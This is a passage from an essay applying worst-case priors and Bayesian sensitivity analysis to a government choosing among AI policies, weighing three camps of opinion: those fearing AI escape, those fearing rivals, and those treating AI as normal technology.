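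Hansen and Sargent reply that the weights behind a cautious choice need not be anyone's beliefs. For many problems, one can calculate a "worst-case prior", the set of weights under which even the best available choice does as badly as possible. They recommend inspecting it to see which possibilities influence the decision, but it depends on the options and on what is at stake. If the government in the example can choose between the three original policies at random, the worst-case prior gives about 63% to the escape camp, 37% to the camp that fears rivals and nothing to the normal-technology camp. If a halt is no longer an option, it gives 100% to the escape camp, although losing that option should not change a planner's opinion of who is right about AI.

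The Bayesian could instead report how far the weights can move before the best policy changes. Suppose one camp's weight varies and the other two share the rest equally. Among the original policies, testing then has the lowest average loss if the escape camp gets between 20% and about 54%, or if the camp that fears rivals gets between about 8% and 45%. It has the lowest average loss whatever weight the normal-technology camp gets. These ranges give a government much of what it would want from a set of priors, without requiring aversion to ambiguity.

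It does not help a government that cannot decide which side of those limits it is on. A planner who gives the escape camp 60% and the others 20% each would choose a halt, while one who weights the camps equally would choose testing. Both would choose the warning-sign plan if it were available, so finding a better policy can matter more than settling the weights. But a planner who gives the camp that fears rivals 60% and the others 20% each would still carry on as before.
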